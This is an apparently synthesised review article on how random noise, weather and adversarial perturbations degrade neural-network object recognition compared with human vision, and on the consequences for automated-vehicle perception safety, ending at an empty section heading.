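# Sensitivity to noise in machine and human perception, and what it means for the safety of automated vehicles

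## Perception, noise and the case for concern about automated vehicles

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving. Cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, collect data about the surroundings. A perception system uses the data to identify what is around the vehicle, such as a car, a lane marking or a cyclist moving left. Nearly all current machine vision relies on neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, in this case large numbers of labelled images. Safety researchers have argued that these programs make errors in poor viewing conditions in which a person could still see well enough to drive. Whether that is true, and how much it matters, depends on how the vehicle processes sensor data and uses the results to control actions such as braking.

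### From the kerb to the brake

Suppose a woman is standing at the kerb at dusk, thirty metres ahead of an automated car, and is about to cross. The camera records the scene as a grid of numbers, a few for each pixel. Radar and lidar measure distances, and radar also measures speeds. The car must still work out from these data that she is a pedestrian. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) describes perception as recovering from such data a conceptual description of the scene that captures the facts relevant to driving.

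An automated vehicle identifies objects with a classifier, a program that assigns an input to one of several categories, such as pedestrian, cyclist, car or waste bin. The classifier computes a score for each category, and the software reports a pedestrian if the pedestrian score passes a threshold. Such a report, for example "pedestrian at this spot", is called a percept. A false positive reports a condition that does not hold, and a false negative is a failure to report one that does. *A Reference Architecture of Human Cyber-Physical Systems* (Damm, Hess and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of each from video systems in highly automated cars. In the first, the system reports a person pictured in an advertisement on a truck as a real person. In the second, it fails to report a real pedestrian in front of the car because of the lighting. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but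 increases false positives.

Even the category "pedestrian" has unclear boundaries. Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither riding nor inside a vehicle, but it is unclear whether a woman standing at the kerb is within the road. The people who label training images may well disagree about her, and the network then learns from inconsistent labels.

Next, the tracking software links percepts from successive images into one history per object, which gives the object's speed and direction. Prediction extends each history forward. The prediction horizon is the stretch of future time over which the vehicle forecasts the motion of others and plans its own, commonly a few seconds. Finally, planning compares possible paths and speeds with the forecasts, and the car brakes if the woman's forecast path crosses its own. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres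 every second, so a one-second delay at any of these stages uses up nearly half the distance to her, and hard braking on a dry road needs most of the rest.

In this design the planner works only from percepts and forecasts, without access to the image, so an early error passes to later stages and changes form along the way. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) lists some of these forms: a misjudged distance, a misread movement at a busy intersection, or a pedestrian mistaken for a stationary object, after which the car carries out a manoeuvre that would have been reasonable if the object had been stationary.

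How well each stage must perform depends on where the vehicle drives. Its makers specify an operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions in which they intend it to work. Czarnecki and Salay propose deriving the requirements for perception from that domain, separately for each fact and situation. A big pothole affects safety, for instance, but slight roughness in the road surface affects only comfort. A vehicle whose domain excludes fog doesn't need a classifier that works in fog, but it does need a reliable way to detect fog.

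### Existence, class and state

Fränzle and Hein (2024), in *Safer Than Perception*, distinguish three types of uncertainty that can remain about the surroundings. Existential uncertainty concerns whether the system has detected all the objects present, or at least all the relevant ones. Classification uncertainty concerns what a detected object is. State uncertainty concerns physical quantities such as its distance and speed.

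The three errors have different consequences for the woman at the kerb. If the system fails to detect her, there is nothing to classify or track, and the planner treats her patch of pavement as empty. If the system detects her but labels her a waste bin (Fränzle and Hein's example), she appears in the vehicle's model of its surroundings, but as an object that is forecast to stay still. If the system classifies her correctly but gets her speed wrong by half a metre per second, its forecast of her position is off by a metre and a half after three seconds, which is nearly half the width of a traffic lane.

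Fränzle and Hein judge that uncertainty about whether an object exists and what class it belongs to remains relatively high. A likely reason is that engineers can study the scatter in distance and speed measurements and reduce it by measuring again, while repeated observation helps less with a wrong label. Damm and colleagues allow higher confidence in a belief when several statistically independent observations support it, but thirty successive images of the same dark coat in the same bad light are hardly independent.

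### What counts as noise

Noise, broadly, is variation in the input that carries no information about the object. Distortion is a broader term for any change that degrades an image. In the safety literature, "noise" refers to at least three things, which behave differently.

Random sensor noise is the most familiar kind. The elements of a camera chip return slightly different values from one moment to the next even when the scene does not change, especially in the dark. These variations are more or less independent from pixel to pixel, so averaging several images removes much of them. Laboratory experiments imitate them by adding random numbers to the pixel values of a photograph.

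Weather and glare affect whole regions of an image. Fog lowers contrast everywhere, a low sun bleaches one part, and a raindrop on the lens blurs a patch. Neighbouring pixels are wrong together for as long as the conditions last, so averaging helps little. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) separates continuous effects, such as blur and changed contrast, from discontinuous ones, such as lens flare and reflected lidar rays. A generative model, a program that learns to produce realistic examples, can easily imitate the continuous effects, but a continuous model cannot perfectly reproduce the discontinuous ones. This is a problem for testing vehicles in simulation, because the effects that are hardest to simulate are also the larger departures from a normal image.

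Small changes chosen to mislead a classifier can be far more effective than random noise of the same size. Most researchers call these changes adversarial perturbations, although the 2023 paper also uses "adversarial" for lens flare, which is not deliberate. A very simple classifier might multiply each of *n* pixel values by a weight and add up the results. If **w** is the list of weights and **δ** is a change to the pixels of overall size ε, the score moves by **w**·**δ**. An attacker who lines the change up with the weights moves the score by ε‖**w**‖, the most that a change of that size can achieve. A random change of the same size typically moves the score by only about ε‖**w**‖/√*n*, because its parts mostly cancel. For an image with a million pixel values, the chosen change is roughly a thousand times as effective. Neural networks are more complicated, but in practice they too can withstand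 heavy random noise and still fail on a tiny calculated change.

People differ from machines most plainly in how they respond to deliberate alterations. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that people still see the original object clearly in altered images that machines misclassify, although the alterations slightly bias people's choices toward the machines' answers. According to the Lamarr Institute's *Plants don't walk on the street*, errors deliberately induced in a driving system are usually obvious to a human observer, who applies several rules about the world at once.

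These findings do not show how a network will perform in fog. A network that fails on calculated changes to an image may still cope with a wet windscreen, and one that performs well under random pixel noise may fail on either. A laboratory group in Tübingen found in 2018 that networks trained on one kind of distortion could still fail badly on another. The claim that machines are "less robust to noise than people" is therefore incomplete unless both the noise and the network are specified.

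### The argument in three steps

The case for concern rests on three claims. Learned classifiers tolerate noise less well than people do. Society demands that vehicles fail far less often than any classifier errs. And it is hard to tell in advance which of a classifier's errors will matter. If all three hold, an automated vehicle will misperceive things that a human driver would have perceived correctly, it will do so much too often to meet society's safety standard, and its makers cannot simply concentrate on the few dangerous cases.

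The first claim comes in stronger and weaker versions. Fränzle and Hein make only a weak one, that machine perception could not, as of 2024, guarantee significantly better performance than human vision in complex street scenes under rain, fog or blinding sun. This is compatible with machines and people being equally good. The second claim does not depend on the first, because even if machines did see significantly better than people, they argue, the error rates would remain orders of magnitude above the safety target. An earlier chapter with the same main title, by Fränzle, Hagemann, Damm and colleagues (2023), cites a 2017 study in which the Tübingen group compared people and networks on degraded images, but its abstract also focuses on the gap between individual misclassifications and the risk that society accepts, and does not compare machines with people.

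*A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture* (2022) justifies comparing machines with people on the grounds that society already assumes the perception of a mature, unimpaired person is good enough for driving, though imperfect. New drivers, for example, don't have to prove the error rate of their visual systems. The same assumption could partly justify accepting a machine, but only if it performed at least as well as such a person in the same conditions, including rain and glare.

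### From errors per percept to errors per hour

The size of the gap in the second claim is easy to work out roughly. If a fraction *p* of percepts is wrong and the vehicle relies on one fresh percept every *t* seconds, the number of errors per hour is *p* × 3600/*t*. A chart by the British self-driving company Five AI, in course slides from the University of Edinburgh (2026), assumes one decision every two seconds at an average of 20 mph, which makes 1,800 decisions an hour. Counting a single percept for each decision gives these figures:

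| Error rate per percept | Errors per hour | Average time between errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 180 | 20 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8 | 33 minutes |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.00018 | about 5,600 hours |
| 3 in 10 billion | 0.00000055 | about 1.8 million hours |

The top row corresponds to a figure in Fränzle and Hein, who write that classification accuracy easily falls below 90% in non-ideal visibility and that detection rates often drop below two-thirds. They cite the 2017 Tübingen study, which tested object recognition in degraded images in a laboratory, so the numbers illustrate the problem but do not measure any vehicle's performance. The second row describes a classifier a hundred times better.

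The Five AI chart puts human performance at one error in ten million, well below the error rate it gives for the best machine perception of 2020. At 20 mph, that is one error in about 110,000 miles, close to the chart's figure of 150,000 for a collision, if that figure is in miles. The human number evidently includes only mistakes that end in a crash, and not every time a driver takes a bin for a person and looks again. The bottom row is calculated backwards from Lala (2022), which put deaths caused by human drivers in the United States in 2020 at 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of driving.

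The first row counts wrong percepts and the last counts deaths, and the ratio between them is about 330 million to one. A vehicle with 180 wrong percepts an hour would therefore match the human record only if no more than one error in 330 million killed somebody. The ratio does not predict deaths, because it does not show how many errors would actually be fatal. The count of wrong percepts is also crude. A real vehicle handles many objects many times a second, which raises the count, and combines several sensors and successive images before acting, which lowers it. Errors also cluster, because the bad light that hid the woman in one image will probably hide her in the next.

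Even so, Fränzle and Hein explain why most errors are harmless. A car that has to stop at a crossing needs to detect only one of the people on it. Placing a cyclist slightly to one side of her true position seldom changes whether a manoeuvre is possible. An obstacle in the lane calls for the same detour whether the classifier labels it a tyre or a trash container, and locating it a little too close only makes the detour longer. The vehicle acts on a combination of percepts, and many single errors don't change the combined result. The two *Safer Than Perception* papers turn this observation into a method for bounding the risk of a wrong decision.

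### Which errors matter

Even if most perceptual errors are harmless, it is hard to single out the harmful ones to work on, because harm does not depend on the percept alone. Damm and colleagues call an object relevant if it can influence the vehicle in a way that could prevent it from achieving its goals. Suppose the classifier labels a woman at the kerb as a waste bin. The error does no harm if she stays where she is and the car keeps to its lane, but it may kill her if she steps out or the car swings towards the kerb to pass something in the road. A percept is therefore relevant if an error in it could make a planned manoeuvre unsafe. The list of relevant percepts changes with the plan, and the plan depends on forecasts that rest on those same percepts.

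Engineers cannot easily settle the matter by driving until the dangerous errors appear. Demonstrating the safety of an automated driving system takes an unfeasible amount of testing, a problem Berk et al. (2018) call the "approval trap". The last row of the table suggests why, since a fleet would have to drive for about 1.8 million hours to expect one death at the human rate, and one death is very little evidence about a rate. Czarnecki and Salay add that some relevant situations are "unknown unknowns", which developers cannot construct from what they already know and can discover only through extensive testing and data collection in the field.

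## The 2017 and 2018 laboratory comparisons of people and neural networks

The claim that learned classifiers tolerate noise less well than people was first based on a few laboratory experiments from 2017 and 2018. A group at the University of Tübingen ran the largest of them, and two researchers at Arizona State University ran others independently. The networks they tested are long out of date, but the experiments still matter because safety papers such as Fränzle and Hein's still cite them, and because their design determines how far the results apply to cars.

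### The Tübingen experiment

In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) gave people and neural networks the same kind of photographs and the same sixteen possible answers. The answers were five animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six everyday objects (bottle, chair, clock, knife, oven and keyboard). The photographs came from ImageNet, a public collection of labelled pictures used to train and compare classifiers. ImageNet's labels are much finer, with over a hundred breeds of dog, so the researchers grouped them into categories that a person can name at a glance. If the label with the highest score was "German shepherd", the network's answer counted as "dog".

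Each person sat in a dark room with their chin on a rest. A small square appeared at the centre of the screen for 300 milliseconds, followed by the photograph for 200 milliseconds and then a patch of blotchy random noise in the same place for another 200. The person then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of sixteen icons, and not clicking in time counted as a wrong answer.

The short display and the patch of noise, called a mask, were meant to make the comparison fair. Signals in the brain run forward from the eye through a series of visual areas, but many connections also run backward, so later areas can influence earlier ones. The networks had no such feedback, and information passed through them only once, from the pixels to the answer. Removing the picture after a fifth of a second and masking it gives the brain as little chance as possible to use feedback. Drivers have no such restriction,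 so the design puts people at a disadvantage when the results are used to judge road safety.

In the noise experiment the researchers first turned each photograph grey, with brightness running from 0 for black to 1 for white. They then cut the contrast to 30%, which squeezed all the brightness values into the range from 0.35 to 0.65. Finally they added a separate random number to every pixel. A pixel of brightness *x* therefore became

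*x*′ = 0.3*x* + 0.35 + *u*,

where *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between −*w* and *w*. The number *w* is the noise width, and the experiment used eight values of it, from 0 to 0.9. At a width of 0.1 the noise can shift a pixel by up to a third of the whole brightness range that the picture occupies. At 0.35 the noisy values just fit between black and white, and anything wider runs over the ends, where the researchers had to cut it off.

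Five students, one of them an author of the paper, took part in the noise experiment. Each judged 1,280 different photographs, 160 at each noise width. They were compared with AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, three well-known networks published between 2012 and 2015 and trained on ImageNet's ordinary photographs. The test pictures came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had probably been trained on the clean versions, which should have helped them.

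### Accuracy as the noise grows

| | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy at width 0.1 | Width at which accuracy is about 46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average of five) | 80.5% | 75.1% | 0.35 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 0.10 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 0.08 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 0.06 |

Without noise, VGG-16 was nine percentage points more accurate than people, and GoogLeNet was about as accurate as people. At a noise width of 0.1, people had lost about five percentage points of accuracy, and each network had lost between 46 and 51. The last column compares how much noise it took to bring people and each network down to roughly the same accuracy. By that measure, people withstood noise three and a half to six times as wide as the networks did. At a width of 0.35, people still got nearly half the pictures right, while all three networks were down to chance, which is 6.25% with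 sixteen categories.

Even the pictures without noise were grey and faint, which may be why the scores on them look low for such an easy task. On grey photographs at full contrast, people, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet all scored between 91% and 94%.

The size of the gap between people and networks depended on how the researchers altered the images. When they only lowered the contrast, AlexNet and GoogLeNet did worse than people, but VGG-16 did not. The researchers also tested "eidolons", images distorted by computer and meant to look roughly as objects do in the corner of the eye. At a medium strength of one version of this distortion, people recognised 75.3% of the images and the networks recognised 38.3% on average.

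People also coped well with eidolons, which, as Geirhos and colleagues point out, nobody has had much practice seeing. This is evidence against the objection that people owe their lead to years of practice at looking through rain and snow. *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* (Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann, 2023) later found that four- to six-year-olds, who have had little time to practise, already did better on distorted pictures than networks trained on ImageNet alone, although networks trained on far larger collections have since caught up with adults. The children's test used only pictures that at least two adults had recognised in earlier experiments, which somewhat favours people.

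### One answer for every picture

At a noise width of 0.35, each network put most pictures in a single category. AlexNet labelled 92% of all pictures "bottle", GoogLeNet labelled 86% "bottle", and VGG-16 labelled 63% "dog". People also got many pictures wrong, but their answers remained spread over the sixteen categories.

Geirhos and colleagues measured this spread with entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

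where *p*ᵢ is the fraction of answers that fall in category *i*. An observer who uses all sixteen categories equally often reaches the maximum of 4 bits, and one who always gives the same answer scores 0. AlexNet and GoogLeNet were close to 0 from a width of 0.6 upward. A sensible observer who can see nothing might fall back on whatever is most common, but the networks' favourites did not match the most common categories in their training pictures, and they changed from one network and one distortion to another.

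The follow-up study, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018), found the same collapse in ResNet-152, a much deeper network, which answered "bottle" for nearly every picture under strong noise. It also measured the networks' certainty by how concentrated their scores were on a few labels. Certainty generally fell as pictures got worse, as it should, but under random noise and eidolons, all the networks became more certain again at some of the higher levels. For a vehicle, this may be worse than the errors, since software that relies on low scores to detect bad viewing conditions would get no warning.

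The collapse does not seem to come only from the way the researchers chose the network's answers, which was to take the category with the highest score, even if it led by very little. A reviewer of *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) suggested softening the scores and drawing each answer at random in proportion to them, in a review that the machine-learning conference NIPS published with the paper. Geirhos and colleagues tried this with a network called ResNet-50. By the time its answers were as varied as people's, its accuracy at a noise width of 0.1 had dropped below 10%, against 75% for people. Softening the scores made the answers more varied but did not uncover any information about the picture that the original method had missed.

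In 2017 the Tübingen group suggested that people may see the noise as a layer in front of the object, like dirt on a window, whereas the networks may treat it as part of the object and its texture. Vision scientists think that an intermediate stage of human vision sorts surfaces by depth, and these networks had no component designed to do so. The suggestion would fit the networks' collapse onto one answer, because they would treat all pictures with the same speckle as sharing a texture. It remained a conjecture, since the 2017 experiment measured only answers and could not show what in the pictures the networks had responded to. Later experiments investigated this.

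### Dog breeds and unlimited time

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, found the same ranking with a very different design. They recruited 15 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and let them look at each picture for as long as they liked. Participants had to tell apart ten breeds of dog and could consult labelled examples on the screen. Each picture appeared first in its most distorted version. Anyone who got it wrong saw a less distorted version later, and anyone who got it right was also credited with all the less distorted versions. The networks went through the same procedure.

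On clean pictures people scored 92.9%, after Dodge and Karam excluded a participant who scored 8%, about chance level. The networks did roughly as well on clean pictures, but people scored far higher under blur and random noise. People's lead therefore does not depend on a 200-millisecond display or on sixteen easy categories. It also does not depend on the particular noise used in Tübingen, since Dodge and Karam used Gaussian noise, which is drawn from a bell curve. There was little correlation between the breeds that people confused with one another and those that the networks confused. Blur reduced people's accuracy faster than noise did, and the reverse was true for the networks.

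Dodge and Karam then retrained their networks on distorted pictures of dogs. The networks improved but still performed well below people. The researchers had only 25 training photographs of each breed, which weakens this evidence.

*Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) reports their second experiment, in which eight people in a laboratory saw each picture for 100 milliseconds. The categories were easy ones, such as flamingo and elephant. This time the retrained networks came close to people at most levels of distortion and fell behind only at the strongest. Dodge and Karam also criticise the Tübingen comparison for using only networks that had not trained on distorted images, when the people had probably already seen some. If so, the results of that comparison might reflect the training pictures more than the networks.

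### Networks that train on noise

The 2018 Tübingen study addressed this criticism. Its first half extended the comparison to twelve distortions and 82,880 human trials, using the networks ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet. People and networks performed about equally well when the researchers removed or inverted the colours. People did slightly better on low-contrast pictures and on two manipulations of the pattern of light and dark. Their lead was larger on random noise, blur, rotated pictures, pictures reduced to their fine detail, and three versions of the eidolons.

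Geirhos and colleagues then trained copies of ResNet-50 from scratch, each on a single kind of distortion. Each network consistently beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on. So the structure of such a network does not prevent it from recognising objects under heavy noise.

However, this skill did not carry over to other types of noise. A specialist network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly selected pixels black or white, did no better than chance on the uniform noise of the 2017 experiment, and a network trained on uniform noise did hardly better on salt-and-pepper noise. The two types of noise look much alike to people. The researchers had only informal comparisons for salt-and-pepper noise, but Huber and colleagues later tested adults on it and found that they remained far above chance with 35% of the pixels black or white.

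Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether training on one kind of noise had been too narrow. They trained two more networks on eight kinds of image each, leaving out uniform noise for one and salt-and-pepper noise for the other. Both networks were highly accurate on every kind of image they had trained on, but scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out. A network trained only on that noise scored above 70%. The researchers wrote that an automated car should still recognise objects in a shower of confetti, even if its training contained no confetti. Because no list of distortions can be complete, they think training on each in turn cannot solve the problem.

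One reviewer found these conclusions unsurprising because a network can be expected to do badly on data it was not trained on. That is fair, but the result is still uncomfortable for safety engineers because such a small change in the data was enough to make the network do badly. A manufacturer that had trained its classifier on one kind of speckle would naturally expect it to cope with another.

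Two later studies found that training on one kind of noise helps somewhat with others. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), also from Tübingen, took a ResNet-50 already trained on clean photographs and trained it further with Gaussian noise added to half of the pictures. Its accuracy on salt-and-pepper noise rose from 24% to 57%. They noted that the 2018 study had used far stronger noise, and they found that the strength of the training noise matters a great deal. The training helped least in the conditions where drivers would most need it. Accuracy rose only from 33% to 35% on artificial snow and fell from 46% to 44% on artificial fog.

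Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, also found that training on Gaussian noise helped a network with salt-and-pepper noise. A version trained on two kinds of noise was better than an ordinary network at naming vehicles in 102 real photographs taken in bad weather. They object that the 2018 study trained and tested its networks on the same images. This could have raised the specialists' scores, but it is unlikely to explain why their training did not transfer to other kinds of noise, since familiar pictures should have made unfamiliar noise easier to deal with. Noise-trained networks can also do well without familiar pictures, because one in the 2021 study beat all 20 human participants on pictures it had never seen.

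Transfer therefore seems to depend on how strong the training noise is, how the training proceeds and how similar the two distortions are. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026), which adds noise inside the network instead of to the picture, also reports only limited transfer, with Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise the most compatible pair. The complete failure to transfer in 2018 looks like the extreme case. Still, a manufacturer that has trained a classifier on one distortion has to test it separately on every other distortion that matters, and training on pixel noise is a poor basis for expecting it to handle fog.

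### What the laboratory left out

The comparison used only five observers, but this is less of a problem because each gave over a thousand answers and the gap between people and networks was very large. Jang and colleagues have since repeated the comparison with 20 observers and eight networks of the same generation, again showing each picture for 200 milliseconds. They mixed object and noise in varying proportions to find the mixture at which each person or network got half the pictures right. People needed the object to make up about 26% of the mixture, and the networks needed about 54%. With cloud-like noise, in which neighbouring pixels vary together, the figures were 32% and 45%, so the gap was less than half as wide.

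The procedure probably understated what people can do. The Tübingen group showed each picture only briefly and also mixed easy and hard pictures at random, which tends to lower people's scores. A driver sees a moving scene for seconds at a time and can look again.

Applying the results to vehicles is harder. Authors sometimes take this step within a single paragraph. *Category-specific perceptual learning of robust object recognition modelled using deep neural networks* opens with people driving through snow, rain and fog, then contrasts them with standard networks that do poorly on noisy pictures. Nobody drove in these experiments. The Tübingen photographs filled about three degrees of the visual field, roughly as tall as a woman appears from thirty metres away, but "person" was not among the sixteen possible answers. Of those sixteen, only cars, trucks, bicycles and perhaps dogs and cats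 are things a vehicle regularly has to avoid.

The observers also knew that every picture contained one of the sixteen objects. The task therefore tested only classification and left out the error that Fränzle and Hein call existential, in which the system fails to notice that anything is there. All mistakes counted equally, whether a truck was mistaken for a car or for a bottle. The networks had only a single still image, without the radar, lidar or earlier camera images that a vehicle can use.

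The choice of noise matters most. Random pixel noise produced one of the widest gaps between people and networks, but it is also the easiest kind for a car to remove by averaging. The twelve distortions did not include fog, glare or raindrops on the lens. The closest to fog was low contrast, on which people did only slightly better than the networks.

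## Experiments on why noise misleads neural networks

The laboratory comparisons of 2017 and 2018 showed that the networks of the time lost accuracy in random noise much faster than people did, but did not explain why. Researchers have since looked for the cause in the geometry of large images, the features that networks rely on, the images they are trained on and how information flows through the networks. Some of this work concerns worst-case changes, the small alterations that mislead a particular classifier most, and its explanations do not necessarily apply to a grainy camera image taken at night.

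### How small changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why worst-case changes to an image affect a classifier more than random ones. When a classifier adds up weighted pixel values, changes that match the signs of the weights accumulate, while random changes mostly cancel. If each of *n* weights is +1 or −1 and every pixel value changes by the same small amount *e*, the score moves by *ne* in the worst case, but typically by only *e*√*n* when the signs of the changes are random.

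A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for the networks in these experiments, has three values per pixel, so *n* is 150,528. The worst-case change is √*n*, or about 388, times as effective as a random one. Ordinary image files store each value as one of 256 levels, and nobody can see a change of one level. In the worst case, changing every value by one level (1/255 of the full range) moves this score by 590, while a random change of the same size typically moves it by about 1.5. The ratio is somewhat smaller when the weights differ in size, about 310 if they follow a bell curve.

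*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a lower ratio in a small worked example. With 2,500 inputs, random noise had to be at least 15 times as large as the worst-case change to do damage, while the square root of the number of inputs would give a ratio of 50. The example counted noise as damaging once it changed the label 1% of the time, which takes much less random noise than is typically needed to change the label.

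*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) shows that an image and its worst-case altered version do not lie in a region where the network acts as a single linear function, and that the network is less linear in the worst-case direction than in random ones. The strict form of Goodfellow and colleagues' argument is therefore wrong. They argued that although real networks are not weighted sums, their components behave almost linearly, because such components are easier to train, and that this is enough for small changes to add up.

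The square-root rule still holds because it requires much less, only that the decision boundary be roughly flat near the image. This boundary is the surface in the space of all possible images on which two categories have equal scores. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the rule holds approximately for slightly curved boundaries and then tested it on real networks, including two from the VGG family. They allowed changes only along a random selection of directions in image space and searched for the smallest change that altered the label. With a hundredth of the directions available, the rule predicts that this change will be √100 = 10 times as large as the smallest change when all directions are allowed. For the two VGG networks, the average ratio over 1,000 images was 10.4. A boundary made of many small linear pieces can evidently still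 be nearly flat overall.

Fawzi and colleagues point out that a network with a nearly flat boundary can withstand plenty of random noise even if a worst-case change hundreds of times smaller would alter its answer. The geometry therefore explains why worst-case changes are so effective, but not why random noise should impair networks more than people, and if anything it makes the 2017 results more puzzling.

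### From error rate to distance

The two kinds of error are nevertheless connected, as Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, showed. Suppose that a flat boundary lies at distance *d* from a clean image, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. However many values there are, the noise moves the image by a random amount with standard deviation σ along any one direction, including the direction straight towards the boundary. The classifier errs when that movement exceeds *d*. Its error rate μ is therefore

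μ = Φ(−*d*/σ), which gives *d* = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(*t*) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below *t*.

If the classifier errs on 1% of the noisy copies of an image when σ is 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33 and the nearest error is about 0.23 away from the clean image. The total length of the noise is typically σ√*n*, where *n* is the number of pixel values, which comes to about 39 for a 224 by 224 colour image. The nearest error is therefore roughly 170 times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy copy is, even though the classifier is right about 99% of those copies.

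Ford and colleagues checked this relation on ImageNet networks and on networks for much smaller images. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that a computer search could find. Most images fell close to the predicted line. For one photograph of a panda, the predicted distance to the nearest version that the network would label "miniature poodle" was 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189.

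They also used a theorem about the bell curve, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which applies to boundaries of any shape. It shows that, for a given error rate in noise, a flat boundary keeps errors as far as possible from the typical noisy image. Any classifier that often makes errors in random noise must therefore also have errors very close to most noisy images.

However, cutting the error rate at σ = 0.1 from 1% to one in a million, an enormous improvement for a vehicle, would only double the distance to the nearest error by the same formula, from 0.23 to 0.48. A network could match people in random noise and still fail on tiny worst-case changes. The formula also takes the error rate in noise as given, so it cannot explain why, at a noise width of 0.1 in the 2017 experiment, VGG-16 got 56% of the pictures wrong and people got 25% wrong.

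Ford and colleagues found that training networks against random noise or worst-case changes made them worse at recognizing images with fog or low contrast. At the strongest contrast reduction, an ordinary network for small images scored 85.7%, while one trained on worst-case changes scored 55.3%.

### Texture and shape

One of their side results suggests that networks depend on very fine detail. A network trained on Gaussian noise recognised 57% of a set of extremely noisy ImageNet pictures. It recognised only 10% of them after JPEG compression, the usual way of storing photographs, although people can hardly tell the two versions apart.

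The fine detail in a photograph is mostly texture, such as fur, bark or brickwork, which looks much the same from one patch to the next. An elephant has both a characteristic skin and a characteristic outline, so one cannot tell from a classifier's accuracy on elephant photographs which of the two it uses. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 images in which texture and outline conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the surface patterns of another. Ten people and four networks sorted the images into the same sixteen categories as in the earlier Tübingen experiments, and the researchers told the people that there was no right or wrong answer.

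Each image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. When people named one of the two objects, they chose the one that matched the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 did so 22.1% of the time and otherwise chose the one that matched the texture. These percentages exclude answers that matched neither object, which were common because many of the images were hard to recognise.

A network needs to learn little about shapes to do well on ImageNet. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and had no information about how the patches fitted together. The correct label was still among its five highest-scoring labels for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures.

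Random pixel noise is bound to damage texture before shape. The texture of fur consists of brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, and noise that is independent from pixel to pixel adds false differences of the same kind. An outline extends much further, and averaging 100 pixels along an edge reduces the noise to a tenth while hardly weakening the edge. This would also explain why Jang and colleagues found a smaller gap between people and networks with cloud-like noise, which was harder than pixel noise for people but easier for networks. Its blotches are coarse enough to interfere with outlines.

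To test whether reliance on texture causes the weakness, Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet in which every picture had the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to identify the object. The share of its answers based on shape rather than texture rose from 22% to 81%. Although it had not trained on any of the distortions they tried, it also did better than the ordinary network on all of them except blur, and performed almost as well as people. The distortions included uniform noise. They concluded that people may be robust to distortions because they recognise objects by shape.

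The older networks do not fit this conclusion well. The table lists their share of shape answers next to their accuracy in the 2017 noise experiment.

| | Shape answers when shape and texture conflict | Accuracy at noise width 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 75.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 19.3% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 34.0% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 44.0% |

People rank first in both columns, but the order of the networks is reversed between the two. Of the three networks, AlexNet relied on shape the most and coped with noise the worst. Three networks are a small sample, and VGG-16 was also the most accurate of them on clean pictures. But AlexNet lost slightly more accuracy to noise than the others did, even when each network is compared with its own accuracy on clean pictures.

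Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) make a more direct challenge in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*. Repainting the training pictures makes texture useless, but it also makes the pictures far more varied, and either change could explain the improvement. To separate the two effects, Mummadi and colleagues trained small networks on 20 ImageNet categories. Some learned from repainted pictures and others from edge maps, which are line drawings that a program extracts from photographs. All then trained further with ordinary photographs mixed in.

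Mummadi and colleagues credit the variety of styles in the training pictures for robustness to distortion, and regard the preference for shape as a by-product. Of 400 pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the ordinary network labelled 63 by shape, the one trained on repainted pictures labelled 144, and the one trained on edge maps labelled 155. Repainting considerably improved robustness, but edge maps brought no consistent improvement, even though they produced a slightly stronger preference for shape. Training on blends of a natural photograph and a repainted edge map gave the greatest robustness, although including the photograph strongly reduced the preference for shape.

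In experiments by Mummadi and colleagues, a preference for shape was neither sufficient nor necessary to make a network robust. Pixel noise could still plausibly mislead networks by spoiling fine detail, because a network can rely less on fine detail without relying on the outline of the whole object. They also found that a network trained on ordinary photographs already contains features that survive distortion but gives them little weight. They made the network considerably more robust by using distorted pictures to adjust only the few parameters that scale and shift the signals between its layers. Networks therefore seem to handle noise poorly largely because of what ordinary training rewards.

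### Blur and low contrast during learning

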